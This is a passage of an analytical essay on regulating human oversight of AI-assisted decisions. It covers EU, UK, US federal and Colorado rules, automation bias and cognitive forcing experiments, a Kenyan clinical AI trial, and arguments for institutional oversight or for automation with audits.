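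In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign off every result. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks a score for how likely a person is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her data. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

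Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a decision counts as automated under the GDPR if the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the person in charge had real power to decide otherwise. A bank could therefore follow the AI Act's rules on the conditions for human oversight, training its officers, warning them about automation bias and giving them full authority to override the system, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR if the officers relied decisively on the system's output.

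That makes *SCHUFA* the better safeguard against rubber-stamping, but it is hard to apply. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. How often an officer agrees with the score does not show whether the officer really decided. If the score is right 98% of the time, an officer who checks every file carefully will also agree with it about 98% of the time. A court would learn more from the cases where the score was wrong, or from what the officer read besides the score.

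Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's reliability or health. Ministers can make regulations to specify which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. Without such regulations, courts and the data protection regulator face much the same problem of proof as in the EU.

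The answer matters less in the UK, where the 2025 Act allows most significant decisions to be fully automated but keeps the tighter restrictions for sensitive data such as health records. If no person was meaningfully involved, the organisation must tell the affected person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The UK therefore relies less on having a person in every decision and more on later review for people who ask for it, which is consistent with the argument from contest.

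Under US law, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that it must enable health professionals to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when they diagnose or treat a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how it applies the criteria in January 2026 guidance, which replaced a 2022 version. It says developers should describe the software's inputs, logic and supporting evidence in terms the professional can understand.

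Under the guidance, software also fails the criterion and remains a regulated device if it supports a critical decision that a clinician must make urgently. The FDA does not expect the clinician to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. A tool that warns of an imminent cardiac arrest would therefore fail, but one that suggests possible causes of a long-standing cough could pass.

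A developer meets the fourth criterion by making independent review possible, and nobody has to show that doctors actually do it. An explanation that doctors could read but usually skip may be enough to keep the software outside device regulation. Because the possibility of human review substitutes for the FDA's own scrutiny of such software, it is important to know how often doctors do the review.

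### From state recommendations to Colorado's law

In the United States, much of the general work on human oversight has taken place in the states. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and they analysed the reports that 18 of them had published. Several of the reports recommended human oversight. Georgia's committee wanted policymakers to encourage both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop arrangements, particularly in sensitive sectors. New Jersey's directed state agencies to ensure that people "remain actively involved" when the agencies use generative AI, and Washington's called for "appropriate human agency and oversight".

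These recommendations are sensible but hard to follow. The Georgia recommendation covers both approving each decision and monitoring a system from a distance, which require very different numbers of staff. Migineishvili and colleagues found that terms such as "high-risk" often had no practical definition in the reports. Only 27% of the reports mentioned over-reliance or unsafe use as a risk, so many committees seem not to have considered how oversight might fail. Oregon's committee more usefully suggested developing a framework for deciding which uses of AI need a human in the loop.

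Colorado has gone furthest in turning such ideas into a definition. A state committee had asked for clarification of which "consequential decisions" the state's 2024 AI law covered. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a narrower replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new act covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and public benefits. It also covers health care, but organisations subject to the federal health privacy law are mostly exempt, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026).

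A person who suffers an adverse outcome can ask for "meaningful human review". The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines this as review by someone with authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained for the task, consider the available relevant primary evidence and have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must not "default to the system output".

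That last condition is close to a direct ban on automation bias, whereas the EU AI Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. The condition raises the same problem of proving what a reviewer was thinking, but the condition about primary evidence makes this easier, because an investigator can check whether the reviewer opened the applicant's payslips. Reading the payslips also gives the reviewer evidence to weigh against the score, which a general warning about bias does not.

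Deployers have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Because people can request it only after an adverse outcome, it cannot correct mistaken approvals. A reliable borrower whom the AI rejected can ask for review, but someone who received an unaffordable loan on the AI's advice cannot. People who do not know their rights, or who assume the computer was correct, will not ask for review.

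The state attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the day the law takes effect. The August 2026 draft would have required a reviewer who had not made the original decision and who, where feasible, worked outside the decision-maker's reporting line. The deployer would have had to protect the reviewer from retaliation and answer within 45 days. The draft also barred automated decision tools from assisting in the review. This would stop a second AI from steering the reviewer but also rule out tools that might help her find an error. To judge what was commercially reasonable, the deployer would have weighed the cost and its own resources against the severity of the harm. The draft presumed that review was reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need.

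The attorney general revised the draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) acknowledged constructive changes but asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two consumer and children's groups in asking for stronger rules.

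Enforcement will depend heavily on the attorney general, because the act gives individuals no new right to sue. Until the end of 2029, businesses will generally have 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. A lawsuit by xAI over the 2024 law adds further uncertainty. Mondaq reports that xAI sued in April 2026, the US Justice Department joined the case, and the court suspended enforcement of the 2024 law on 27 April.

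### What each rule requires of the person

The general rules differ most in whether anybody has to look at an individual case. Lawyers and health insurers have separate duties.

| Rule | Must a person look at each case? | What the rule requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(1)–(4) | No | Overseers can understand the system, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
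| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Yes, for each biometric match the deployer acts on | Two competent people separately confirm the match, with exceptions for police, border and asylum work | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | The decision does not rest decisively on the automated output | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Usually only on request | Meaningful involvement in the decision, or safeguards that include human intervention | Enacted |
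| FDA guidance, fourth criterion | No | A health professional can review the basis for the recommendation independently | Issued January 2026 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Only on request, after an adverse outcome | A trained reviewer with authority considers primary evidence and does not default to the output | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court delays it |

Only the FDA guidance treats lack of time as a reason to discount human review. Under the other rules, a bank could give a well-trained officer full authority to overturn scores but only three minutes to review each file. A European court might conclude that the scores had decided those cases, and a Colorado reviewer could hardly read the primary evidence in that time, but neither law sets a minimum review time. The AI Act will require "necessary support" for overseers, which might include enough time, although the text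 does not mention time. The deployer sets the workload and has a financial reason to keep reviews short.

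## The case for requiring people to think before they accept AI advice

A loan officer with training, authority and plenty of time can still accept an AI's score without thinking about the applicant. If she ignores the confidence figure and simply agrees with the score, neither the figure nor her review helps the applicant. Some philosophers and designers therefore conclude that rules should address how reviewers reason.

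*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two ways a user's reasoning can fail. In weak automation bias, the user follows the system without looking at contrary evidence that is easily available. In strong automation bias, the user has seen that evidence and follows the system anyway. Requiring the user to open the file may prevent the weak form, which resembles negligence. It won't change the decision of an officer who has read the payslips, sees that they contradict the score, and goes with the score because the computer is usually right. Whether she is making a mistake depends on how much weight her own reasons deserve.

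### Should a reliable AI's answer replace one's own reasons?

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the argument for AI preemptionism, the view that when an AI system is an epistemic authority, its output should replace the user's own reasons instead of being added to them. An epistemic authority is roughly someone whom you rightly recognise as much better placed than you to find the truth in some field, as a doctor is for most patients. On this argument, an AI system can be an authority too, because what matters is reliability, and a system can be reliable without having beliefs. According to the track-record argument, if an authority is right more often than you are, you do best by adopting its answers, because mixing in your own reasons can only lead you away from the better source.

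Lange rejects this conclusion for three reasons, and thinks each is more serious for AI than for human experts. First, an authority may not know something the user knows, and users are more likely to assume that a system with a record of success has already taken everything into account. Second, people who have set their own reasons aside cannot easily discover that they are trusting a bad authority, and an AI system rarely shows the hesitation or incoherence that reveals a bad expert. Third, a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis no longer has any grounds for what she believes.

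Only the point about missing knowledge directly challenges the track-record argument, which concerns accuracy. A doctor could have no grounds of her own and still be right more often. The other two objections matter more over time, since someone has to notice when a good system becomes unreliable. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) point out in *Autonomy by Design* that problems are harder to notice with AI than with an MRI scanner, where radiologists can see that a patient hasn't held their breath and know that the image will be poor.

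Lange proposes instead that the output should count as one reason among others. In practice, the user defers to the system unless the question lies outside the field in which it has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not take into account. In any of these cases, the user should hold back or reconsider.

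### When the user's own reasons are only noise

Suppose an AI gets 990 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and the user's own view is no better than a coin toss. They will disagree about 500 times, and the AI will be right in about 495 of those cases. If the user follows her own view in a fifth of the disagreements, she overrides the AI 100 times. On average, 99 of those overrides turn a right answer into a wrong one and one corrects a mistake. She ends up with 892 right answers, while a preemptionist, who always accepts the AI's answer, would have had 990.

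Lange's view holds up in this case, but only because it leads to the same decision as the view it was meant to replace. None of the four exceptions applies, so the user defers. Somebody who weighed her reasons correctly would also defer, because a reason no better than a coin toss deserves no weight.

A user may mistake noise in her own judgement for something the system has missed, and she could then use the exception for reasons the system did not consider to override it. A stricter test would be whether she can name a fact that the system did not have. Knowing that the patient stopped taking a drug last week would pass, but a weaker reader's second look at the same scan would not. If the AI is much better than the user, a duty to think should therefore require her to look for missing or contrary evidence. Redoing the AI's work is worthwhile when the two are closer in skill and tend to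 make different mistakes.

Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that when somebody's life or health is at stake, the person who makes the decision owes those affected a justification based on the facts of the case, and "the system is usually right" is not enough. This is a good reason to make a doctor look for exceptions and understand what she is approving, but a poor reason to let her hunch count, since a patient in the example above would much rather have the 990.

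### Five ways to make people think

In one design, users record their own answer before they see the AI's. A radiologist, for example, records her reading of a scan, sees the software's reading, and then keeps or changes her own. If the two readings differ, she knows the case needs another look. The AI cannot influence her first reading, though she may then defend that reading against good advice.

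A gentler method is to delay the advice. The software makes the user wait, perhaps for 30 seconds, in the hope that she forms her own view first. Another version shows the advice only when she asks for it.

Organisations can require users to justify a decision in writing before it takes effect. Jovchevski and colleagues observe that some organisations demand extensive justification only from people who depart from the system's recommendation, which makes disagreeing harder than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. Requiring reasons only for overrides could therefore increase over-reliance, so users should also have to give reasons when they accept a recommendation.

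A "reflection machine" asks questions instead of giving answers. It might ask a doctor why the software suggested a diagnosis, point out an inconsistency in the patient's data, or propose a less likely disease. Jovchevski and colleagues expect people to defer to it less, because a question gives them no finding to adopt. They also favour systems that present "defeaters", which are evidence against the system's own recommendation. Software that suggests condition A would also display the laboratory values that fit condition B better. This suits a user whose unaided judgement is poor, because it gives her specific evidence to weigh, though too many defeaters would overload her. Jovchevski and colleagues argue for these designs but do not report a trial of them.

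In the remaining design, the person works through the case alone, and the AI interrupts only if it detects a likely mistake.

### What the experiments found

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the founding experiment on cognitive forcing, from 2021. Zana Buçinca of Harvard University and colleagues recruited about 200 people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in three meals out of four. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click before they saw the advice. The rest had no AI.

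| Share who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think before they accepted the AI's advice reduced the harm from wrong advice by a little under half, but did not significantly change their overall scores. Because the AI was right three times in four, the averages imply that forcing slightly lowered scores when the advice was right, from about 72% to 67%. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower their overall scores.

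The experiment is also known for finding that, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The average ratings were close, at 3.62 out of 5 for forcing and 3.78 for immediate advice, a gap that could be due to chance. The conflict was clearer among participants who enjoy mental effort, who gained the most from forcing but liked it significantly less than immediate advice. Forcing helped the others spot the right ingredient to remove but did not significantly improve their complete answers. A rule requiring such designs might therefore do the least for the people who most need a push. There may be many such people. An analysis of more than 100 studies, cited in Communications of the ACM, found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

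Newer experiments suggest that the type of thinking matters more than the amount. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people used an AI that produced a plan and a draft for a writing task. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental load. Combining the two exercises seemed to bring no further benefit and may have been harmful. Users nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful, so a regulator who chose designs by user satisfaction would have missed the one that reduced over-reliance most.

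Giving people only part of an explanation, so that they have to work out the rest, can also reduce over-reliance. It did so in two studies reported in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that partial solutions protected people less than complete ones. It also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Making answers easier to check may therefore reduce over-reliance more than making them harder to accept.

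*AI Watchdog* also reports an experiment in which three forcing designs clearly failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. The 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. The designs worked especially badly for people who do not enjoy mental effort. This result should count for more than its size suggests, because judging the risk of violence is much closer to the tasks that regulators worry about than replacing an ingredient in a meal.

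### The AI as second checker in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tried the second-checker design with real patients. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied its tool, AI Consult, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician completes each part. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers a comment that the clinician can ignore. She must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but she can still leave her decision unchanged.

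Penda randomly gave the tool to 57 clinicians at 15 clinics, while 49 others worked without it. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period, with coaching | Visits needed to avoid one error, main period |
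|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 14 |

The first-month reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool were then finishing 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda then arranged coaching by respected colleagues and told each clinician how her rate of unresolved alerts compared with her peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Clinicians with the tool also came to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests that they learned from the tool.

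Coaching probably explains some of the improvement, but Penda also made the software faster and its alerts more reliable during the first month. Visits were longer with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only fairly well on whether it contained an error.

The larger question is whether patients benefited, and two studies found no statistically significant improvement. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. A randomised trial of the same tool followed, with 9,691 patients and no added incentives for clinicians to use it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that before adjustment, treatment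 failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. Michigan Public (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, a figure adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics. Treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to show whether the tool reduces them.

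Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool more highly than those of clinicians without it. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, they judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% and partly in 57%, and the reviewers considered 72% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in 232 cases, so they must have followed at least part of it in most of the cases where their response was considered unjustified.

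The clinicians in Nairobi had formed their own view before the AI commented, as advocates of cognitive forcing recommend, and their main failing was relying on it too little. Both studies compared the tool with no AI, so neither shows whether an AI that checks a clinician's judgement afterwards is better than one that gives its advice first.

### What a rule could require

A rule requiring a specific interface design would be the easiest to check for compliance. For example, a regulator could require diagnostic software to hide its recommendation until the doctor has recorded her own. But a design that helps with one task can fail with another, and it may do harm if the AI is very accurate. A better rule would require providers to test their interfaces on realistic cases, including some where the AI's advice is wrong, and show that users' overall accuracy improves.

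Training could use the same kind of cases. Practice with immediate feedback could teach staff what AI mistakes look like, whereas they would learn from a lecture on automation bias only that AI systems make mistakes. The puzzle-solvers in Shaw and Nave's study became more selective about accepting AI advice when they received both feedback and payment for right answers. A rule could also set a minimum time per case. This would take more staff hours and give people time to think, but it could not make them use that time to think.

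Incentives can influence how people use AI advice, but they are easy to get wrong. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, small payments made people only a little more cautious. Penda's comparisons between colleagues appear to have had a larger effect, but they rewarded clinicians for resolving the AI's alerts, which would encourage over-reliance if the system were less accurate. Paying people for each override would encourage under-reliance. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which holding people accountable for their overall accuracy reduced errors, while holding them accountable for a different part of the task did not. An employer that hides test cases in the normal workload could apply this finding by rewarding staff both for accepting correct advice and for rejecting wrong advice.

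Existing law contains parts of a requirement to think before accepting AI advice. The EU AI Act requires separate checks of biometric matches, which comes close to requiring independent thought, and both it and Colorado's act call for trained reviewers. Neither act requires a person to record an answer before seeing the AI's, sets a minimum time per case or rewards good overrides.

### Annoyance, routine clicking and paternalism

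Experts may reasonably resent software that makes them explain decisions they have made thousands of times, and they may also need it less. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of automation bias was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did their own kind of work. Many of the other studies used online workers with little reason to care about the answer. Penda's experience suggests that experts will tolerate interruptions if they are rare and usually justified. Its developers had to relax the threshold for red alerts after early versions produced too many. All 36 clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said that it improved their care, though the 21 who did not answer may have been less enthusiastic. A rule could follow this example by interrupting people only when doing so is most likely to change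 a decision.

A more serious problem is that people may click through prompts without thinking. In Penda's first month, compulsory pop-ups barely changed how many alerts clinicians resolved, although technical faults kept some alerts from appearing reliably. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that people may answer a reflection machine's questions as mechanically as they tick a checklist. They propose unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what the user has written. This might work for a while, but they warn that users and software may adapt to each other until the questions become superficial. People can also ask another AI to write their answers, which would satisfy a duty of written justification without anyone having thought about the case. A regulator would therefore have to keep measuring whether people catch errors, because a log of completed prompts is very weak evidence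 that they do.

Whether a rule requiring people to think before they accept AI advice is paternalistic depends on who bears the consequences. A rule that makes a doctor think before she accepts an AI's diagnosis protects her patient, so it is no more paternalistic than a rule that makes her wash her hands. The objection is stronger when an adult asks a chatbot about her own health or money. Making her wait or answer questions first restricts her for her own good, and may drive her to a service with fewer safeguards. For her, a prompt that she can skip or turn off is easier to defend than a compulsory one, even if it prevents fewer mistakes.

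## The case against reviewing every decision

Designs that make reviewers think harder still require a person to review every case. Two groups of critics would drop that requirement for most cases. Institutional critics worry that reviewers make bad systems look safe, so they want the organisation that uses the AI to be accountable for the whole process. Advocates of automation want AI to decide wherever it is measurably more accurate than people, with people auditing the results afterwards, because they worry that reviewing each decision makes good systems less accurate.

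### Green's argument

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, makes the best-known institutional argument. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some insist that officials keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some demand that human involvement be "meaningful". His argument against them has four steps:

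1. The policies protect the public only if people can do what the policies ask, which is to notice when the algorithm is wrong and correct it.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies still reassure everyone. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and so it can adopt tools that it would otherwise have to defend on their merits.
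4. When the algorithm does harm, the blame falls on that front-line official, and the agency's leaders and the vendor escape it.

If all four steps hold, requiring human oversight can leave the public worse off than having no requirement. Step 2 depends on experiments with reviewers. Step 3 is harder to test because it depends on what agencies would have done without the policy. *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 ruling of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, fits Green's account. The court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, although its maker kept the method secret. It required written warnings about the scores and relied on judges not to treat them as decisive. The court might have barred the scores if it couldn't have relied on judges, but nobody can be sure. If an agency would have bought the algorithm without the policy, even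 a weak reviewer may be better than none.

Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public must then review and approve the justification through a democratic process before the agency can adopt the system. For example, a benefits agency that wants caseworkers to check an algorithm's fraud warnings could test the caseworkers by planting false warnings among the real ones. If they missed most of the false warnings, the agency would have to redesign the checks or give up the system.

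Existing policies are based on the assumption that oversight works, whereas Green would require the agency to show that it does. He accepts almost complete automation for some kinds of decision. The weakness of his proposal is that a test before adoption only shows how caseworkers behave when the system is new. They may check less carefully after two years of mostly correct warnings, so an agency would have to repeat the test for as long as it used the system.

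### The moral crumple zone

Green's fourth step draws on an older idea. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents involving complex automated systems and the press coverage that followed. Elish argues that the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her term covers people held responsible for something they had little control over. The Observer lists the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver of an Uber test car as examples.

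In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had reduced its test-car crews from two people to one, and punishing her did not change the remaining person's job, which was to spend hours watching a car that seldom needed intervention.

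Blaming the reviewer for a mistake may take pressure off the managers who set her workload and chose the software, even though they are the ones who could prevent the next mistake. This weakens the argument that human review makes somebody accountable.

### What the human is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) attribute part of the problem to lawmakers who never decide what role the human should play. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker notices that an algorithm is bad at something, such as understanding context, and adds a person who is good at it. The combination then has problems that neither had alone. For example, a loan officer may be good at understanding context but see only a score on her screen.

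Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a human in the loop may serve. In a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants, they might look like this:

| Role | What the person does | Does it require review of every decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Puts wrong scores right | Only if she removes more errors than she adds |
| Resilience | Takes over when the system fails | No, she can be on call |
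| Justificatory | Gives reasons for a decision | Mainly for refusals |
| Dignitary | Lets the applicant deal with a human being | Only for applicants who want it |
| Accountability | Bears legal responsibility | No, a senior manager or the bank can bear it |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that the bank has involved a human | Yes, though she need not do anything useful |
| Friction | Slows decisions down | No, a built-in delay would also do it |
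| Warm body | Keeps a job that automation would remove | Not necessarily, she could do other work |
| Interface | Helps applicants to use the system | Only for those who need help |

Few of these roles need a person in every case, and some conflict with each other. A reviewer meant to slow decisions down will be bad at clearing a queue. Crootof and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should regulate the whole human-in-the-loop system instead of just inserting a person. A law on credit scoring would then have to state the officer's role and what she needs to perform it, such as access to payslips if she is to correct scores.

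### How financial regulators have moved

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, treats approval of every decision as one option among several. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report of 10 June, listed six common forms of oversight:

| Form | What people do | The FSB's example |
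|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Approving a health insurance claim |
| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control while AI helps them monitor performance | Responding to automated alerts |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer sounds frustrated |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | Overseeing AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks themselves |
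| Kill switch | Halt the system or restrict it | Disabling algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and put mistakes right | Reconsidering a refused loan |

The FSB suggested human-in-the-loop approval where accuracy matters more than speed. This assumes that human approval makes decisions more accurate, which Green disputes. Elsewhere the consultation was closer to his view. It advised firms to assess whether their overseers are effective, reward them for the quality of their decisions, and investigate staff who approve everything an AI agent recommends. It also advised firms to have each system monitored by people who did not help build it.

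The final report, published on 15 October, put more weight on human approval. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* says the report calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. One trigger in the June version was a transaction above a certain value. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, which is another reason one test before adoption is not enough.

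Breeden (2026) made a more practical objection in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave on 30 June as deputy governor of the Bank of England. Discussing agents that trade in financial markets or do a household's shopping, she called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes. A reviewer who saw one transaction at a time would also miss some of the dangers she described. If many trading agents react to the same event in the same way, each trade may look sensible even though the trades together make the market fall faster. Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide controls that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse.

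Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called the speech a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient. The speech has not yet led to new rules from the UK's other main financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. The authority's examples of good practice, published on 19 October, apply existing requirements to AI, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). The authority expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas. It found that some firms had installed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, which left no clear route for challenging decisions when risks emerged.

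These regulators share Green's view that responsibility belongs higher up, but they leave out half of his remedy. He wants the public to approve a government system before an agency uses it, whereas the FSB leaves that judgement to a firm's board and senior management. A board may accept a profitable system that turns away reliable borrowers, who have no say.

### The argument for letting AI decide

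Advocates of automation start from an old finding in psychology that simple statistical formulas often predict better than experts do. Critics of formulas answer with the "broken leg" case, in which a formula may predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict better. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl accepted that such cases exist, but argued that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula do so too often, and end up predicting less accurately than if they had always followed it.

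Evidence from hiring suggests that a right to overrule recommendations can make decisions worse, even though managers with nothing to add are free to follow them. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs and had begun to use a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often chose a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one hired people who left sooner. If these managers had made exceptions because they knew something the test had missed, their recruits should have stayed at least as long as those of managers who followed the ratings. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that firms could hire better by limiting managers' discretion. Length of stay is a narrow measure of a good recruit, but the firms cared about it.

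Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz found in an experiment with professional radiologists that seeing an AI's predictions did not, on average, improve their diagnoses (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image, and so gave too much weight to agreement between them. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, hospitals should give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

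Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol developed the idea in *Beyond Assistance* (2025), which argues for separating the roles of radiologists and AI. Under one arrangement they propose, AI can handle straightforward cases alone while radiologists concentrate on the difficult ones. This proposal is more limited than replacing radiologists, and it depends on sorting the cases correctly.

Some medical AI already works without a reviewer. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, without requiring a specialist to interpret the image. Its inventor, the eye doctor Michael Abràmoff, argues that makers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' mistakes. He has a financial interest in such systems, but his position would avoid the moral crumple zone, because the nurse who takes the photograph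 would not be held responsible for the diagnosis. Utah is testing a similar approach for some prescriptions.

The law professor Andrew Woods also supports the proposal. *Robophobia* (2022), from the electronic evidence organisation EDRM, discusses an article by Woods, who thinks that people are unreasonably biased against machines and suggests keeping biased decision-makers out of the loop. EDRM's reviewer, a lawyer who has long promoted searches in which people and AI work together, balked at excluding people by default.

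Auditing has a clear advantage over reviewing each case, because an auditor who finds a pattern of errors can have the system changed for everyone who comes later, while an override corrects only one decision. But auditors need to know the right answer, and a bank can check its refusals properly only by lending to some applicants it would have refused and waiting to see whether they repay. Audits also come too late to help patients whose cancer the system has already missed.

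### Appeals without routine review

Removing the reviewer can also remove the person who would hear complaints. This matters to both groups of critics, because even a well-governed system or a very accurate one will make some mistakes, and the people affected may know things that nobody asked about. The FSB lists contestability as a separate form of oversight, which suggests an answer. A bank can let software make every decision and still employ people to hear appeals.

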